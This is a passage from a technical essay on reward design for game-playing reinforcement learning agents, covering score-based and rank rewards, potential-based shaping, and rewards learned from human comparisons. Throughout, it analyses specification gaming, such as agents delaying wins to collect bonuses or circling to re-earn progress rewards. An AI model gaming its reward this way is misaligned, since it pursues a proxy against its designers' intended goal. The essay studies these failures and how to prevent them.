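An obvious remedy is to make the reward the final difference in points. However, this can make an agent risk a win for a larger score. Suppose a Go agent can win by 10 points for certain, or attempt something that wins by 29 points if it works and loses by 10 if it fails. An agent rewarded only for winning never makes the attempt. An agent rewarded for the difference in points should make it whenever

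$$29p - 10(1-p) > 10,$$

which means whenever $p$ exceeds 20/39, or about 51 percent. It will accept an almost even chance of losing a game that it has already won.

Pasqualini and colleagues trained a version of Leela Zero on this reward, on a 9×9 board. They called it Leela Zero Score and stopped training after 1.4 million games of self-play, when it was no longer improving. It was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, so by the Elo formula it would beat SAI about once in 5,600 games. It also lost 14 of 15 games to one of the paper's authors, a strong amateur. In several balanced positions it played for a larger score when it could have taken a narrow win, and lost as a result.

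This looks like an agent gaming a proxy for winning, but these failed attempts also lost it points, so at least some of them were weak play. To distinguish gaming from weak play, we would need to know whether it scored more points on average than a win-trained program against the same opponents. Pasqualini and colleagues compare the programs only by wins. The training also differed in other ways. For example, the team kept a new Leela Zero Score network only if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games against the old one, while SAI's main run adopted each new network without a test.

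The same change of reward helped in Carcassonne, a board game in which players draw tiles at random and place them to score points. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two Monte Carlo tree search programs, one rewarded with +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss and the other with the difference in points. The points version won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first. The programs did no learning beforehand and made only 400 simulations. With so few, the difference in points may have given more information than whether the game was won. The size of the rewards may also explain the wins, because tree search adds a bonus for rarely tried moves to each move's average reward, and that bonus counts for less when rewards are large. So these wins are weak evidence about which reward would be better for a fully trained agent.

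KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, combines the two aims. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its utility for a final difference of $x$ points as

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards points along a curve that flattens at both ends, so the program gains little by pursuing an unlikely huge score. Here $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the score the network predicts at the start of each search, so the curve is always steepest around that score. Wu set the weight $c$ to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

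With $c = 0.4$, the second term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is worth at least 0.6 and any loss at most −0.6. The term still changes how much risk KataGo should take. In the earlier example, on a 19×19 board with a predicted lead of 10 points, the certain win is worth 1, the larger win 1.2 and the loss about −1.21. KataGo should therefore try for the larger win when $p$ exceeds about 92 percent. This means risking up to about an 8 percent chance of losing to gain 19 points, compared with no risk under a pure win reward and up to 49 percent under a pure points reward.

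Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. He reports that training was less efficient when he removed the network's predictions of the score and of who would own each part of the board. This shows that predicting points helps the network learn, but it does not measure the effect of rewarding them.

SAI keeps the win-or-loss reward during training and changes the game's handicap instead. Its network estimates the probability that the current player would win with $x$ extra points:

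$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected lead and $\beta$ measures the network's confidence in it. (This version omits the usual compensation for the second player.) Suppose two moves lead to expected leads of 10 and 14 points, with $\beta = 1$. Both win more than 99.99 percent of the time, so the chance of winning alone hardly distinguishes them. If the player is docked 10 points, the probabilities become 50 and 98 percent. The network learns these probabilities because some training games branch from the middle of other games, with a new handicap that makes the position roughly even.

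When SAI chooses a move, a setting controls how far it shifts the score. At the lowest setting SAI plays the real game, and at the highest it adds or subtracts enough points to make the current position look even. SAI then has to win by more if it is ahead, and gets imaginary bonus points if it is behind. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains why the program calculates this adjustment once, from the current position, instead of recalculating it for each future position. If it recalculated, a blunder that turned a winning position into a losing one would earn bonus points, and the search would underestimate how bad the blunder was.

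Morandin and colleagues measured how much playing for extra points reduced the networks' win rate. As White against a much weaker network, their three strongest networks won 97.2 percent of games when playing the real game, by 7.5 points on average. With the strongest adjustment, they won 80.8 percent, by about 31 points. The margins cover only the games they won, so losing more of the close games could explain part of the increase. When they played Black against an equal opponent and were usually behind, their win rate fell from 30 percent to less than 1 percent.

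Much of that second loss came from the imaginary bonus points. When Morandin and colleagues applied a slightly milder adjustment, and only in positions where SAI rated its chances above 50 percent, SAI won 26.8 percent of games as Black. The trained networks stay the same and only the quantity they maximise when choosing a move changes, so the lost wins come from the objective rather than from worse training. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one with Leela Zero Score.

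### Rewarding a result by its rank

KataGo's curve and SAI's adjustment both leave the designer to choose how much risk a given number of points is worth. Schmidt and colleagues wanted a reward that needed only a ranking of outcomes. They tested it in the *opposition game*, which is based on chess endgames. Each player starts with one king on their own back row of a board three squares wide and nine long. Players take turns moving their king one square in any direction, and win by reaching the opposite back row or capturing the other king.

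There are nine possible starting positions, and under perfect play one side always wins. But from some positions that arise later, neither king can make progress. The researchers therefore declare a draw after 180 moves, counting both players' moves. They compare four rewards, all between −1 and 1:

- The plain result gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
- The hand-tuned reward falls evenly from +1 for an immediate win to 0 for a win at the time limit. Losses mirror this, from −1 to 0.
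- The rank reward compares the outcome with those of recent training games. If it is better than a fraction $f$ of them for the same side, the reward is $2f-1$. A quick win therefore ranks above a slow win, and a slow loss above a quick loss.
- The rank reward with a bonus widens the gap between wins and losses. It treats each game as half of a two-game match, paired in turn with every recent game. A player who wins both halves gets 1 point, but one who wins the match only on speed gets $\alpha$ points, here 0.5.

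Unlike the small penalty for every move discussed earlier, the last three rewards give the agent no reason to lose quickly.

The rank reward still assigns numbers to outcomes, but past games determine them. Suppose the recent games consist of 50 wins and 50 losses, all of different lengths. The quickest win is then worth 1, the slowest win 0.01 and the slowest loss −0.01. An agent should therefore give up a certain slowest win for a gamble between the quickest win and the slowest loss whenever the chance of winning is above about 2 percent. With the bonus, these outcomes are worth about 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, and the threshold rises to about 50 percent. Letting past games set the numbers can thus reward surprisingly reckless play, and the choice of $\alpha$ brings back some of the tuning that the method was meant to avoid.

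The agents use a small neural network with two outputs, or *heads*. One head suggests moves. In some agents, the other is a *value head*, which directly predicts the expected reward. A value head does not work well with the rank rewards, because the same outcome can be worth a different amount a few games later. Agents with rank rewards therefore use an *outcome head*, which predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and how many moves remain if the game ends in a win or a loss. The program then looks up each outcome's current reward and averages the rewards, weighted by probability. For example, it might combine a 60 percent chance of a win in 11 moves, a 35 percent chance of a loss in 14, and a 5 percent chance of a draw. The plain and hand-tuned rewards can work with either head.

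The agent trains in rounds of 25 self-play games, and the rank rewards use the last five rounds. After each round, it plays 18 games against a perfect player, two from each starting position. The researchers score these games with the hand-tuned reward and measure the shortfall in "demerits", from 0 for perfect play to 18 for losing every game instantly.

The hand-tuned agents quickly reached optimal play. The agent with the plain rank reward started slowly, since it had no earlier games to compare with, but then learned quickly. The agent with the bonus improved faster at first, then got stuck for a while near 5 demerits. During this time it kept choosing moves that preserved a theoretical win but delayed the end of the game, until the time limit made the game a draw. The plain-result agents also ran out of time against the perfect player and took a while to unlearn this. Even at the end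 of training, they did not resist as long as possible in losing positions, so they never settled at 0 demerits.

### Was the delay gaming?

Delaying a won game until it times out is weak play, although it looks like specification gaming because the agent seems to have found a way to avoid finishing. The agent earns less reward by delaying. Under the plain result, a timeout gives 0 where a win would have given 1. Under the rank reward with a bonus, a draw is worth less than any win, and each further delay makes even a win worth less. In both cases, a better optimiser of the same reward would have finished the game.

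The plain reward may still have made this mistake harder to unlearn. A delaying move keeps the game theoretically won, so it has the same value as a quick win until the limit gets close. In self-play, the opponent may also blunder in the meantime, which a perfect player would never do, so the delay does no harm. This explanation fits the agent with the bonus less well, because its reward favours quick wins. Schmidt and colleagues say only that it took time to get past the plateau "in this case", so the plateau may not be typical of the reward.

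The plain-result agents resist poorly for a different reason. In a lost position against a perfect player, they get −1 whatever they do, so they have no reason to delay the loss. If the designer wants long resistance, the reward omits that goal. But I would not call this gaming, because the agent gains nothing by losing quickly.

The scoring also favours agents trained on the hand-tuned reward, because the demerits come from that same reward, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge. The plain-result agents received demerits for slow wins and quick losses, which their own reward treated as no worse than any others. The count also mixes failures of very different importance. Losing 20 moves too early adds only 0.11 demerits, while letting a won game time out can add more than 0.9. With a solver like the one described earlier for Connect Four, an experimenter could report missed wins and slow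 wins separately.

### What happens when only wins count?

*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) compares end-of-game rewards in nine board games, including Othello, Hex and Breakthrough. All the rewards put wins above draws and draws above losses, but some also depend on the final score, the speed of the win or the number of moves that each player had available. The paper scores every agent by the percentage of games it wins, which should favour a reward based only on the result. Each agent trained for 48 hours, and the experiment repeated this 48 times.

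Agents rewarded only for the plain result did worst in seven of the nine games. They won 40.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 54.9 percent for agents given one of the rewards for winning quickly. In the three games where the experiment used the final score as a reward, agents trained on it won between 67.9 and 70.6 percent of the time, while the plain-result agents won between 33.5 and 49.8 percent. But extra detail in the reward did not always help. In Othello, agents rewarded for having more moves available than the opponent won only 18.5 percent of the time.

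The test counts only wins, so gaming their reward cannot explain why the plain-result agents did badly. They were weaker players, probably because the plain result gave them less to learn from. Part of the gap may also come from the networks, since those trained on the plain result squeezed their output into the range from −1 to 1 and the others did not.

The richer rewards carry their own risk, which is that a program may give up a proven win for a higher estimated score. Suppose the program has proved that one move wins by 5 points, while its network estimates that another will win by 12. A program that maximises the expected score picks the second move, even though the estimate may be wrong. The paper's remedy, called *completion*, compares proven results first and uses the score only to break ties, so a proven win beats any position the program has not yet solved. Every agent in the nine-game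 comparison used completion, so their high win rates do not show how often the richer rewards would have led them to give up a proven win without it.

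## When do intermediate rewards create a new exploit?

An agent that receives a single reward at the end of a game has to work out which of its moves earned it. In Connect Four, it may place 21 discs before it learns the result. If it wins after a poor opening, the poor moves get credit along with the good ones, and it takes many more games to correct this. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of a football game in which a player gets credit or punishment only after a goal.

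In larger games, an untrained agent may hardly ever see a good result. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players raise armies on a grid, see only the cells near their own, and win by capturing the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) explains that an agent that starts by acting randomly captures the base on a full-size board so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from.

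Designers add intermediate rewards to shorten the delay before an agent gets useful feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a measure of this delay called the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time can depend on the size of one critical part of the task rather than the size of the whole task. However, intermediate rewards also give the agent something to collect besides the reward for the final result.

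### Putting off a win to collect bonuses

Suppose a designer wants a Connect Four agent to build threats. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0.3 for every move that leaves it with an *open three* while the game continues. An open three is three of the agent's discs in a line with the fourth cell empty. The discount factor is 0.95.

The agent already has an open three and can win on this move. If it plays elsewhere on two moves, still has an open three after each, and then wins, its return is

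$$0.3 + 0.95\times 0.3 + 0.95^2\times 1 = 0.3 + 0.285 + 0.9025 = 1.4875.$$

Winning at once is worth only 1, because the winning move ends the game and earns no bonus.

If the opponent cannot stop the win, the delay does no harm to a designer who only wants wins. But the agent should also wait when waiting risks a loss. Suppose that after collecting the two bonuses it wins 80 percent of the time and otherwise loses at the same point in the game, for a reward of −1. Its expected return is then about 1.13, still more than the 1 it would get by winning immediately, while its average result falls from 1 to 0.6. This is specification gaming, and a perfect optimiser would do it too. The agent should accept up to about a 27 percent chance of losing a game that it could have won immediately.

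A smaller bonus would remove the incentive to delay a win. Delaying a certain win by one move reduces the agent's return by $1-\gamma$, which is 0.05 here, so the agent gains from waiting only if the bonus is larger than that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to 0.01. Without discounting, any bonus makes a safe delay worthwhile.

### Why differences in potential cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, such as a rough estimate of how promising a position is. Each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

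$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising position and pays when it moves to a less promising one. Over a whole game, nearly all of these terms cancel. Write $s_0$ for the starting position and $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on for the positions that the agent faces afterwards. The extra rewards, with their discounts, are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

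The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. In the same way, $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After $n$ moves, only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of every finished game is 0, the first term disappears. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

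We can use the open three as a potential instead of a bonus. Let $\Phi$ be 0.3 in any unfinished position in which the agent has an open three, and 0 otherwise. In the position where the agent can win at once, the three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Win reward only | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win now | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Win one move later | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
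| Win two moves later | 0.9025 | 1.4875 | 0.6025 |

Each value in the last column is the value in the first column of numbers minus 0.3, so winning now is again the best choice. The agent gained 0.285 when it first made the open three, and it loses 0.3 when the game ends. Keeping the three for another move gives a reward of $0.95\times0.3-0.3=-0.015$ rather than another 0.3.

The cancellation happens in every single game, not only on average, so the ranking of policies survives even when the opponent changes during self-play.

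A potential-based reward can also carry a lot of information. Suppose a Connect Four solver supplies the potential, which is the exact result of perfect play from each position, and there is no discounting. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that turns a won position into a drawn one receives −1 immediately instead of discovering the mistake at the end of the game. Moves that preserve the result bring 0. The agent gets much faster feedback, but its objective is still to win.

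A poor potential also leaves the objective unchanged, although it may slow learning. Bahrpeyma explains this with Wiewiora's result on Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each state. When a table stores these estimates, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as using $\Phi(s)$ for the initial estimates. An agent that chooses actions by comparing their estimates behaves identically in both cases. Experience can therefore correct for a bad potential, just as it can correct bad initial estimates. Learning is more complicated with neural networks. In experiments that Bahrpeyma reviews, Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential measurably affected learning, though in theory it only shifts every return by the same amount.

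*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal, unless we know more about the environment. But not every such change causes gaming. In the example above, a bonus of 0.04 for an open three isn't potential-based, yet it never makes delaying a certain win worthwhile. The designer has to check this for each game unless the bonus is potential-based.

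### What happens at the end of a game

The guarantee depends on setting the potential of finished games to 0. Suppose a designer assigns a potential of 0.3 to each open three and forgets to reset it when the game ends. Without discounting, an agent that starts from an empty board keeps the potential of its final position as extra return. If it loses with four open threes, it gets −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. A draw gives 0, because the board is full and an open three needs an empty cell, so the agent now gets a higher return from this loss than from a draw.

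A time limit can cause the same problem. Consider a gridworld in which the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so that moving closer raises it. An agent that stands still 10 cells away receives

$$0.95\times(-10) - (-10) = 0.5$$

on every step. This looks like a reward for doing nothing, but if the episode never ends, the payments add up to $0.5/0.05 = 10$. An agent that walks to the goal also collects exactly 10 from the shaping. The agent standing still therefore gains nothing by it, despite receiving a positive reward on every step.

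Now suppose the program stops each episode after 20 steps. The agent that stands still has collected only about 6.4, while one that reaches the goal has its full 10. But the shaping now rewards being near the goal when time runs out. This could lead an agent to hurry to a cell beside the goal instead of taking a slower route that would have reached the goal after the cut-off. To prevent this, the designer can treat the cut-off as an ending and set the potential to 0 there. If the cut-off exists only to save computing time, the learner can instead estimate the return that would have followed.

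According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ showed in 2017 that a nonzero terminal potential can change the solution a learner reaches. This mistake is easy to make because a program that computes the potential from the board will usually give the final board a nonzero value too.

### Does it work with two learning players?

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for a single agent. The theorem still applies against a fixed opponent, which is part of the environment, but in self-play both sides keep changing. The usual solution of such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

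Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged in games with any number of players, each with its own reward and its own potential. They subtract each player's potential from that player's expected return for every combination of actions. The potential depends on the state but not on the action, so the subtraction lowers the returns of all the player's options equally. A player who could not gain by changing policy before shaping therefore cannot gain by doing so afterwards. They also proved a converse like the one for a single agent, that for any other kind of added reward there may be a game in which shaping changes the equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko independently published the first result while the paper was under review.

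In Connect Four, ordinary bonuses can change each player's behaviour and also stop the game from being zero-sum. If each agent gets 0.3 per move for its own open threes, both can collect the bonus at once, and two agents that leave each other's threats alone may both score more than they would in a hard-fought game. Potential-based bonuses shift each player's total by a constant, so one player's gain is still the other's loss.

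The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will learn, or whether they will reach one. In a two-player zero-sum game, which equilibrium they learn makes little difference to the result, because each player's expected return is the same in every equilibrium. In other games, shaping could lead the agents to a different equilibrium, with different returns, even though it doesn't change the set of equilibria.

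### Can the agent earn the bonus again?

The rules of a game limit how much reward an agent can collect from an ordinary bonus. In Connect Four, discs never leave the board, and the agent places at most 21 of them. An open three takes three discs, so the agent can collect the bonus at most 19 times. At 0.3 each, the bonuses could total 5.7 without discounting, much more than the reward for a win.

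If each bonus is below 1/19, or about 0.053, all the bonuses in a game add up to less than 1, so every win outscores every draw and every draw outscores every loss. Bonuses this small can still change which risks the agent should take. With a bonus of 0.05, a draw that includes ten bonuses is worth 0.5. The agent should then choose that draw over a line without bonuses that wins 70 percent of the time and otherwise loses, because that line averages only 0.4. If only the result counted, the draw would be worth 0 and the agent should take the line.

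Intermediate rewards are less risky in tic-tac-toe because the agent can collect only a few of them. For example, the earlier bonus gives the agent 0.1 points for having two X's in a line with the third cell open. The agent can earn it after its second, third and fourth marks, but a fifth mark fills the board, so the bonuses total at most 0.3.

Games with reversible moves may go on forever. A king in draughts can move back and forth, and an agent in a gridworld can leave a cell and return to it. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of 0.3 on every move forever is worth $0.3/0.05 = 6$, so if a win is worth 1, the agent earns more by never winning. Without discounting, the total grows for as long as the game lasts, so no bonus is small enough to be safe unless another rule ends the game.

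Whether an intermediate reward creates a new exploit depends on whether the agent can keep repeating the event that earns it. In draughts, the total reward for captures is bounded because captured pieces never return, but a king can earn a reward for threatening a piece again and again by retreating and returning. The boat in CoastRunners could keep scoring by circling in a lagoon because the targets there kept reappearing.

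Basing intermediate rewards on a potential removes the gain from such loops. If the agent moves from a square with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 0.3, it gains 0.285. If it steps back on the next move, it loses 0.3, which discounting reduces to 0.285, so the loss exactly cancels the gain.

### Bicycles, footballs and shields

The standard example of a reward loop is an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent had to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Bahrpeyma, the agent received extra reward for progress and circled repeatedly to collect it instead of going to the goal. *Reward Shaping* (FF, 2021), a set of notes on the paper by Ng and colleagues, adds that riding away from the goal carried no penalty.

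Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 50 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle 10 metres across, about half of each lap brings it closer, by roughly 10 metres. It therefore earns about as much from five laps as from riding straight to the goal, and more from six. If it also lost 1 point for each metre it moved away, a full lap would earn it zero points, as long as there was no discounting.

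With discounting, a simple penalty for moving away does not fully prevent the exploit. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 that moves a metre closer and then a metre back gets a discounted reward of $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$, because the loss comes later than the gain. Repeating this forever yields a total of about 0.51. This exploit is small, but it is why the next state's potential has to be multiplied by $\gamma$. Using minus the distance as the potential, with this discount, removes the exploit.

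Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) instead describe the bicycle's extra reward as a bonus for balancing. In this version, the agent circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall, and staying upright is worth more than arriving. That would be a different mistake, because the agent would earn the bonus by staying upright rather than by repeating the same progress. The progress version seems more likely to be right, since both Bahrpeyma and FF give it. In either version, the agent can collect the extra reward repeatedly without completing the task.

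The same slides give football as a second example. The designer wants a robot to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball can then add up to more than the reward for scoring. If a touch earns 0.1 and a goal earns 1, a robot that taps the ball 50 times earns as much as it would from five goals. Making possession a potential would help, since the robot would have to give back the reward whenever it lost the ball.

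StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, has a less obvious kind of reversible event: some units have shields that grow back when nobody attacks them for a while. Suppose agents get 1 point for each point of damage they do, and an enemy unit has 50 points of shield and 100 of health. Killing it directly earns 150. If the agents strip the shield, retreat until it has grown back, and do this ten times before the kill, they earn 650. A designer might easily miss this by thinking of damage as permanent progress. Rewarding reductions in the enemy's total health and shield, and subtracting points for any recovery, would remove this exploit when there is no discounting.

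Ng and colleagues trace well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not differences in potential. They also give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. The cleaning gridworld mentioned earlier uses potentials to guide its agent to avoid such bugs.

### Bonuses that don't describe progress

Some useful bonuses are hard to turn into a potential by hand. An *exploration bonus*, for example, rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, whether or not they are closer to the goal. Bahrpeyma describes work by Forbes and colleagues in which uncorrected bonuses of this general kind led agents to settle on worse policies in gridworlds with few ordinary rewards.

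Under their correction, the agent receives each bonus immediately, and the program subtracts it before the episode ends. The amount subtracted grows with the delay to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, the program subtracts about 0.316 for a bonus of 0.3 if it does so on the next step, or about 0.33 on the step after. The bonuses and subtractions therefore cancel over the episode. If the program subtracts each bonus in full, and only after the agent has received it, the best policies stay the same, although the agent still gets a prompt reward for exploring.

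Intermediate rewards can also be parts of the intended score, given as the agent earns them. In *Yahtzee*, Pape (2026) trained agents to play the solitaire version of this dice game, in which the player fills 13 categories on a scorecard. After each of the 39 steps in a game, the agent's reward was the change in its total score. These rewards were not discounted, so they added up to the final score, which was the intended objective.

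The best agent had a median score of 241.78, while perfect play averages 254.59. It earned the 35-point bonus for scoring at least 63 in the upper section of the card in only 24.9 percent of games. Giving up this later bonus for immediate points was weak play rather than gaming of an intermediate reward, because the reward included all 35 points and missing them lowered the proxy return too. If Pape had used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a bonus on the final step would have counted for only about 5 points, and neglecting it might have been the best policy under the proxy.

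### Are terminal rewards safer in practice?

Experiments in Generals.io compare a terminal reward with potential-based shaping. Straka and colleagues describe zero v3, an earlier agent that Straka and Schmid trained with shaping because games were long and computing power was limited. Zero v3 won 71.9 percent of games against a version trained without shaping. Without shaping, self-play led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

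For their newer agent, Straka and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained four agents with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and four with the same reward plus differences in the potential

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right).$$

Here $a$ and $l$ are the size of the player's army and the number of cells it owns, and $a'$ and $l'$ are the opponent's. The clip function limits each fraction to between −1 and 1. An agent with 20 percent more army and 10 percent more land than its opponent has a potential of about 0.22. The potential reaches its maximum of 0.6 when the agent has 1.6 times its opponent's army and 1.3 times its land. Rewards were not discounted, and the potential at the end of a game was 0.

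Everything else was the same, including the four random seeds and the hardware. The researchers then rated saved versions of the agents by having them all play one another.

| Training so far | Average lead of the shaped agents | Direct games won by the shaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (about 5,000 rounds) | about 150 Elo | 75% |
| 48 hours (about 10,000 rounds) | about 90 Elo | 65% |

On average, the shaped agents were behind the unshaped ones for the first 1,500 rounds of training. Between 2,500 and 6,000 rounds, each was ahead of the unshaped agent with the same seed. By the end, two of the four pairs were level, and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 Elo. With so few runs, the average lead after 48 hours is uncertain, and we can't tell whether it would have kept shrinking.

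The final agent's reward depended only on wins and losses. It trained for seven days on four processors, with roughly ten times as much experience as the agents in the comparison. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder, and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3 and lost the other to a connection failure. The wins over zero v3 don't show that the terminal reward was better, because the two programs also differ in their networks, training methods and amount of training.

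The final agent also had easier early games, which made rewards less rare without changing the reward function. Training began with the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart, so that even clumsy agents sometimes captured one. The program increased the distance in stages, whenever the agent won at least 60 percent of test games against random play. The agents in the shaping comparison had the same help, so the measured lead is what shaping added beyond the easier early games.

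These results don't support the idea that a terminal reward is safer than potential-based shaping. Both set the same objective, and the shaped agents won more games in the same training time. If chasing land and armies had distracted them from winning, we would expect them to have won fewer. The unshaped version of zero v3 played worse, but its aggressive strategy looks like weak play rather than gaming, since it lost games and therefore reward. However, the experiments measured only playing strength, so an occasional exploit could go unnoticed in an agent that usually wins.

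They also don't cover ordinary bonuses, which carry more risk. Suppose the designer had rewarded the agent with the potential itself on every turn, instead of the change in potential. Games between copies of the agent lasted about 730 turns on average, so an agent with the maximum lead throughout could collect 438 points, compared with 1 for winning. It would collect even more by leaving the opponent's base alone until the game timed out after 2,048 turns. A terminal reward avoids this exploit, and so does rewarding changes in the potential, as Straka and colleagues did.

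Ordinary bonuses sometimes work. Straka and colleagues note that OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, reached superhuman play with frequent hand-designed rewards. A terminal reward is safer than a bonus that the agent can exploit, but an agent trained on it may need more training or easier early games to learn to play well.

### Potentials that change during training

The proof assumes a fixed potential. Designers sometimes prefer one that improves during training, such as a neural network's latest estimate of each position. Pape warns that a learned potential could change the optimal policy if the designer isn't careful.

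A changing potential can keep the guarantee if the program handles the versions correctly. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2012 for rewards of the form

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s),$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the version in use at step $k$. The agent arrives in a position under one version and leaves it under the same version, so the terms still cancel.

The cancellation fails if the learner mixes old and new potentials. Many learners store past moves and train on them again later. Suppose a position's potential rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the learner updates the reward for arriving there but keeps the old penalty for leaving, each visit in the stored games brings a net gain of 0.3, ignoring discounting. The learner may then favour the position just because its potential went up. Updating both terms avoids this false gain. But as Bahrpeyma points out, the shaped reward then changes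 with each update, and the theorem does not cover how well the learner will learn under those conditions.

If a potential depends on the learner's own estimates or stored experience, two agents in the same board position can receive different rewards because their training histories differ. The theorem then applies only if we treat all that internal information as part of the state. Bahrpeyma stresses that a guarantee for this enlarged problem does not guarantee that the best policies in the original game stay the same.

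The programmer also has to explicitly set a learned potential to 0 for finished games. A network that estimates how promising a position is won't necessarily output 0 for a completed win, and may well give it the highest value of all.

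## What changes when the reward is learned from examples or human judgments?

A reward fitted to people's judgments can sometimes capture goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as being a Connect Four opponent that beginners enjoy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such a reward to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 judgments collected in less than an hour.

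The designer no longer has to write a formula for the reward, but gives up exact control over what it contains. For example, a learned reward may include a bonus for open threes that nobody asked for.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues show a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and ask which is better. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them. The researchers chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Training then repeats four steps:

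1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program records clips.
2. A person compares pairs of clips.
3. The program adjusts a *reward model*, a neural network that gives a reward for each step, so that it predicts the person's choices better.
4. The agent trains on the model's rewards, which changes its behaviour and produces new clips.

Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the model's rewards over clip $A$. The predicted probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

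$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores. Elo ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates each player's chance of winning.

Suppose the model gives clip A a total reward of 2 and clip B a total reward of 1. It predicts a 73 percent chance that the person chooses A. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Reducing the total penalty tends to raise the rewards in preferred clips and lower those in rejected ones. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that a few careless answers do not distort the fit too much.

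In their experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. The model has to guess the reward for everything else.

Examples of good play can also supply comparisons. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, recorded an expert playing nine Atari games. In some experiments, their program labelled clips of the expert as better than early clips of the agent. This helped in three games where an agent is unlikely to discover good play by chance. It hurt in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, because the expert never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall.

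### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine the average reward per step. If every step's reward drops by 0.05, both clips in a pair lose the same amount, and the predicted preference between them stays the same. Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero. In their Atari experiments, the agent receives no signal that a game has ended, so it experiences one continuous episode, and adding a constant to every step's reward does not change how policies rank.

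Board games do end, so the constant matters. In the earlier draughts example, a penalty of 0.05 per move made the agent prefer a quick loss to a long draw. Comparing equally long clips would never reveal that problem, so people would have to compare games of different lengths.

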